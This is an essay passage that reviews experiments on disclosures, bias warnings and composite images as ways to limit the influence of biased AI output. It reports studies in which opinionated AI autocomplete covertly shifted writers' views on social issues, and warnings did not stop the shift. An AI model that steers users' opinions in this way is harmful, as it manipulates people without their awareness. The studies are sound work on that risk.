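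The experiment measured agreement with the statements themselves, and no group rated the stereotypes after a period without seeing them. It therefore tests how credible the suggestions were, not whether reading them strengthens a stereotype. The stereotypes were also milder than the insults in Kiritchenko and colleagues' study. The median rating of 3 was neutral, so ratings had plenty of room to move in either direction.

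A more informative notice might even backfire. Readers who take popularity as a sign of truth could find a suggestion more believable after learning that it is a common search, which they would not learn from the label "AI".

### Warnings about bias

A disclosure names the source, and a warning adds that the source may be wrong. The best-known test on language model output comes from two 2026 experiments on opinionated autocomplete by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

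In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group received AI autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that argued for testing, and could accept them with the Tab key. A third group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing and had no autocomplete.

On a five-point scale, people who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. Reading the arguments as a list had a weaker effect. This suggests that arguments persuade more when they appear in the middle of a person's own sentence. The two groups probably did not take in exactly the same content, however, since a person who reads a list once may absorb less than a person who sees a new suggestion every few moments.

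The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words. Because this was their choice, they may differ from the people who wrote alone. Still, the result agrees with the hiring experiment in which people who used more suggestions did not show larger changes in judgement, and it slightly weakens the idea that people persuade themselves by writing.

The second experiment tested warnings. Its 1,097 participants gave their opinions, then weeks later wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional. Opinions moved towards the suggestions, while the control group's did not move.

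Some participants read a warning about the bias before they started, and others learned of it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar messages had worked against misinformation. Most participants had not noticed a problem on their own. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

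If the 1,097 people were split into four equal groups, the experiment could reliably detect a reduction of about 0.24 standard deviations, so it could have missed a warning that removed only a small part of the shift. The researchers wonder whether a warning has to appear beside the biased suggestion to have any effect. The later message's failure is less surprising than the earlier one's, because delayed corrections also worked less well in Peters and Gawronski's experiments.

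### Warnings that did work

Warnings have reduced the influence of a biased AI in a different kind of task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants imagined they were clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. The rule was simple; for example, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was always wrong about one type, in which the two kinds of cell were split 40 to 60. Participants then sorted another 25 samples without the AI.

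In the first experiment, with 175 students, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, with 198 people, half read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misjudged samples of the type that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was gone |
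|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |

The second experiment is more convincing. The warning roughly halved the errors, and the difference was significant across the whole task (p = 0.005). In the first experiment, the groups differed significantly only in the second half of the assisted phase, and only when "20% wrong" was compared with no information. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, but the two messages did not differ significantly from each other.

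People who had read the successful warning still tended to answer as the AI would have on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where no answer was right (59%, against 66% without the warning, a difference that was not significant). In a third experiment, people who had read the warning made more errors with the AI than people who worked without the AI.

Perhaps the main difference from the essay experiment is that participants who doubted the AI could check the cells themselves. Nobody can check a view on the death penalty or a sentence about women and mathematics this way. If this is right, a warning should help with some stereotypic outputs and not others. For example, someone whose photo search for "oven" wrongly returns a picture of a woman can see that the picture has no oven. But someone who reads that men are better leaders can compare the claim only with their existing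 beliefs, which may include the stereotype. This explanation is a guess, because the two sets of experiments also differed in participants, outcome and length.

Nobody appears to have tested the guess on stereotypes. Pan (2025), in *Perceiving Bias in the Age of AI*, another undergraduate thesis, proposes two experiments but does not run them. Participants would read racially biased article summaries from a chatbot, with or without a warning label, and then answer questions about their racial attitudes. Pan expected the label to help at first and to lose its effect over repeated sessions as people stopped noticing it.

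### Pictures that reveal a system's bias

A designer could also show people an image generator's bias directly. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) had Stable Diffusion XL generate a large number of portraits for each of 40 short prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". They aligned the portraits by the eyes and took the median colour at every point. This produced one blurred face per prompt, which gives a quick impression of whom the generator tends to draw. Software classified only six of the 40 faces as women, among them the nurse and the receptionist. The faces for criminal and marginalised identities had darker skin than the others.

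In an online study, 291 American adults saw either these faces or a data table about the same bias, and answered questions about AI before and after. Trust in AI output fell by 0.59 standard deviations, and belief that AI treats groups equally fell by 0.62. These are standard deviations of the individual changes, so the figures are not directly comparable with Cohen's d between two groups. The two displays changed opinions by about the same amount, but people spent 56 seconds on the faces and 83 on the table.

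Ding and colleagues had no group that answered the questions twice without seeing any evidence of bias. Part of the fall may come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted, since the aim of showing biased portraits and then asking about fairness is easy to guess. The comparison between the displays is safer, because any such guessing should affect both groups. The one sign of a difference was that Republicans who saw the faces agreed more strongly than those who saw the table that the patterns were a serious concern (3.90 against 3.02), but this is a subgroup result and needs repeating.

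All of these questions were about AI. The study did not measure whether viewers came away linking dark skin with crime more strongly, which could happen because each portrait pairs a face with a label such as "felon". On the pairing account, the link could form even in a viewer who understands that the display is about the generator and not about felons. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the portraits could reaffirm stereotypes if they circulate without an explanation, but the study did not test how likely that is. Researchers could get some evidence by giving an IAT on race and crime to both groups and to a third group that saw neither display.

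Median composites also make a bias look more complete than it is. The median keeps what more than half of the pictures share at each point. If 55% of a generator's doctors are men, the composite can look much like one from a generator whose doctors are 95% men. A table can show that difference, but someone who sees only the composite face may conclude that the system never draws a female doctor.
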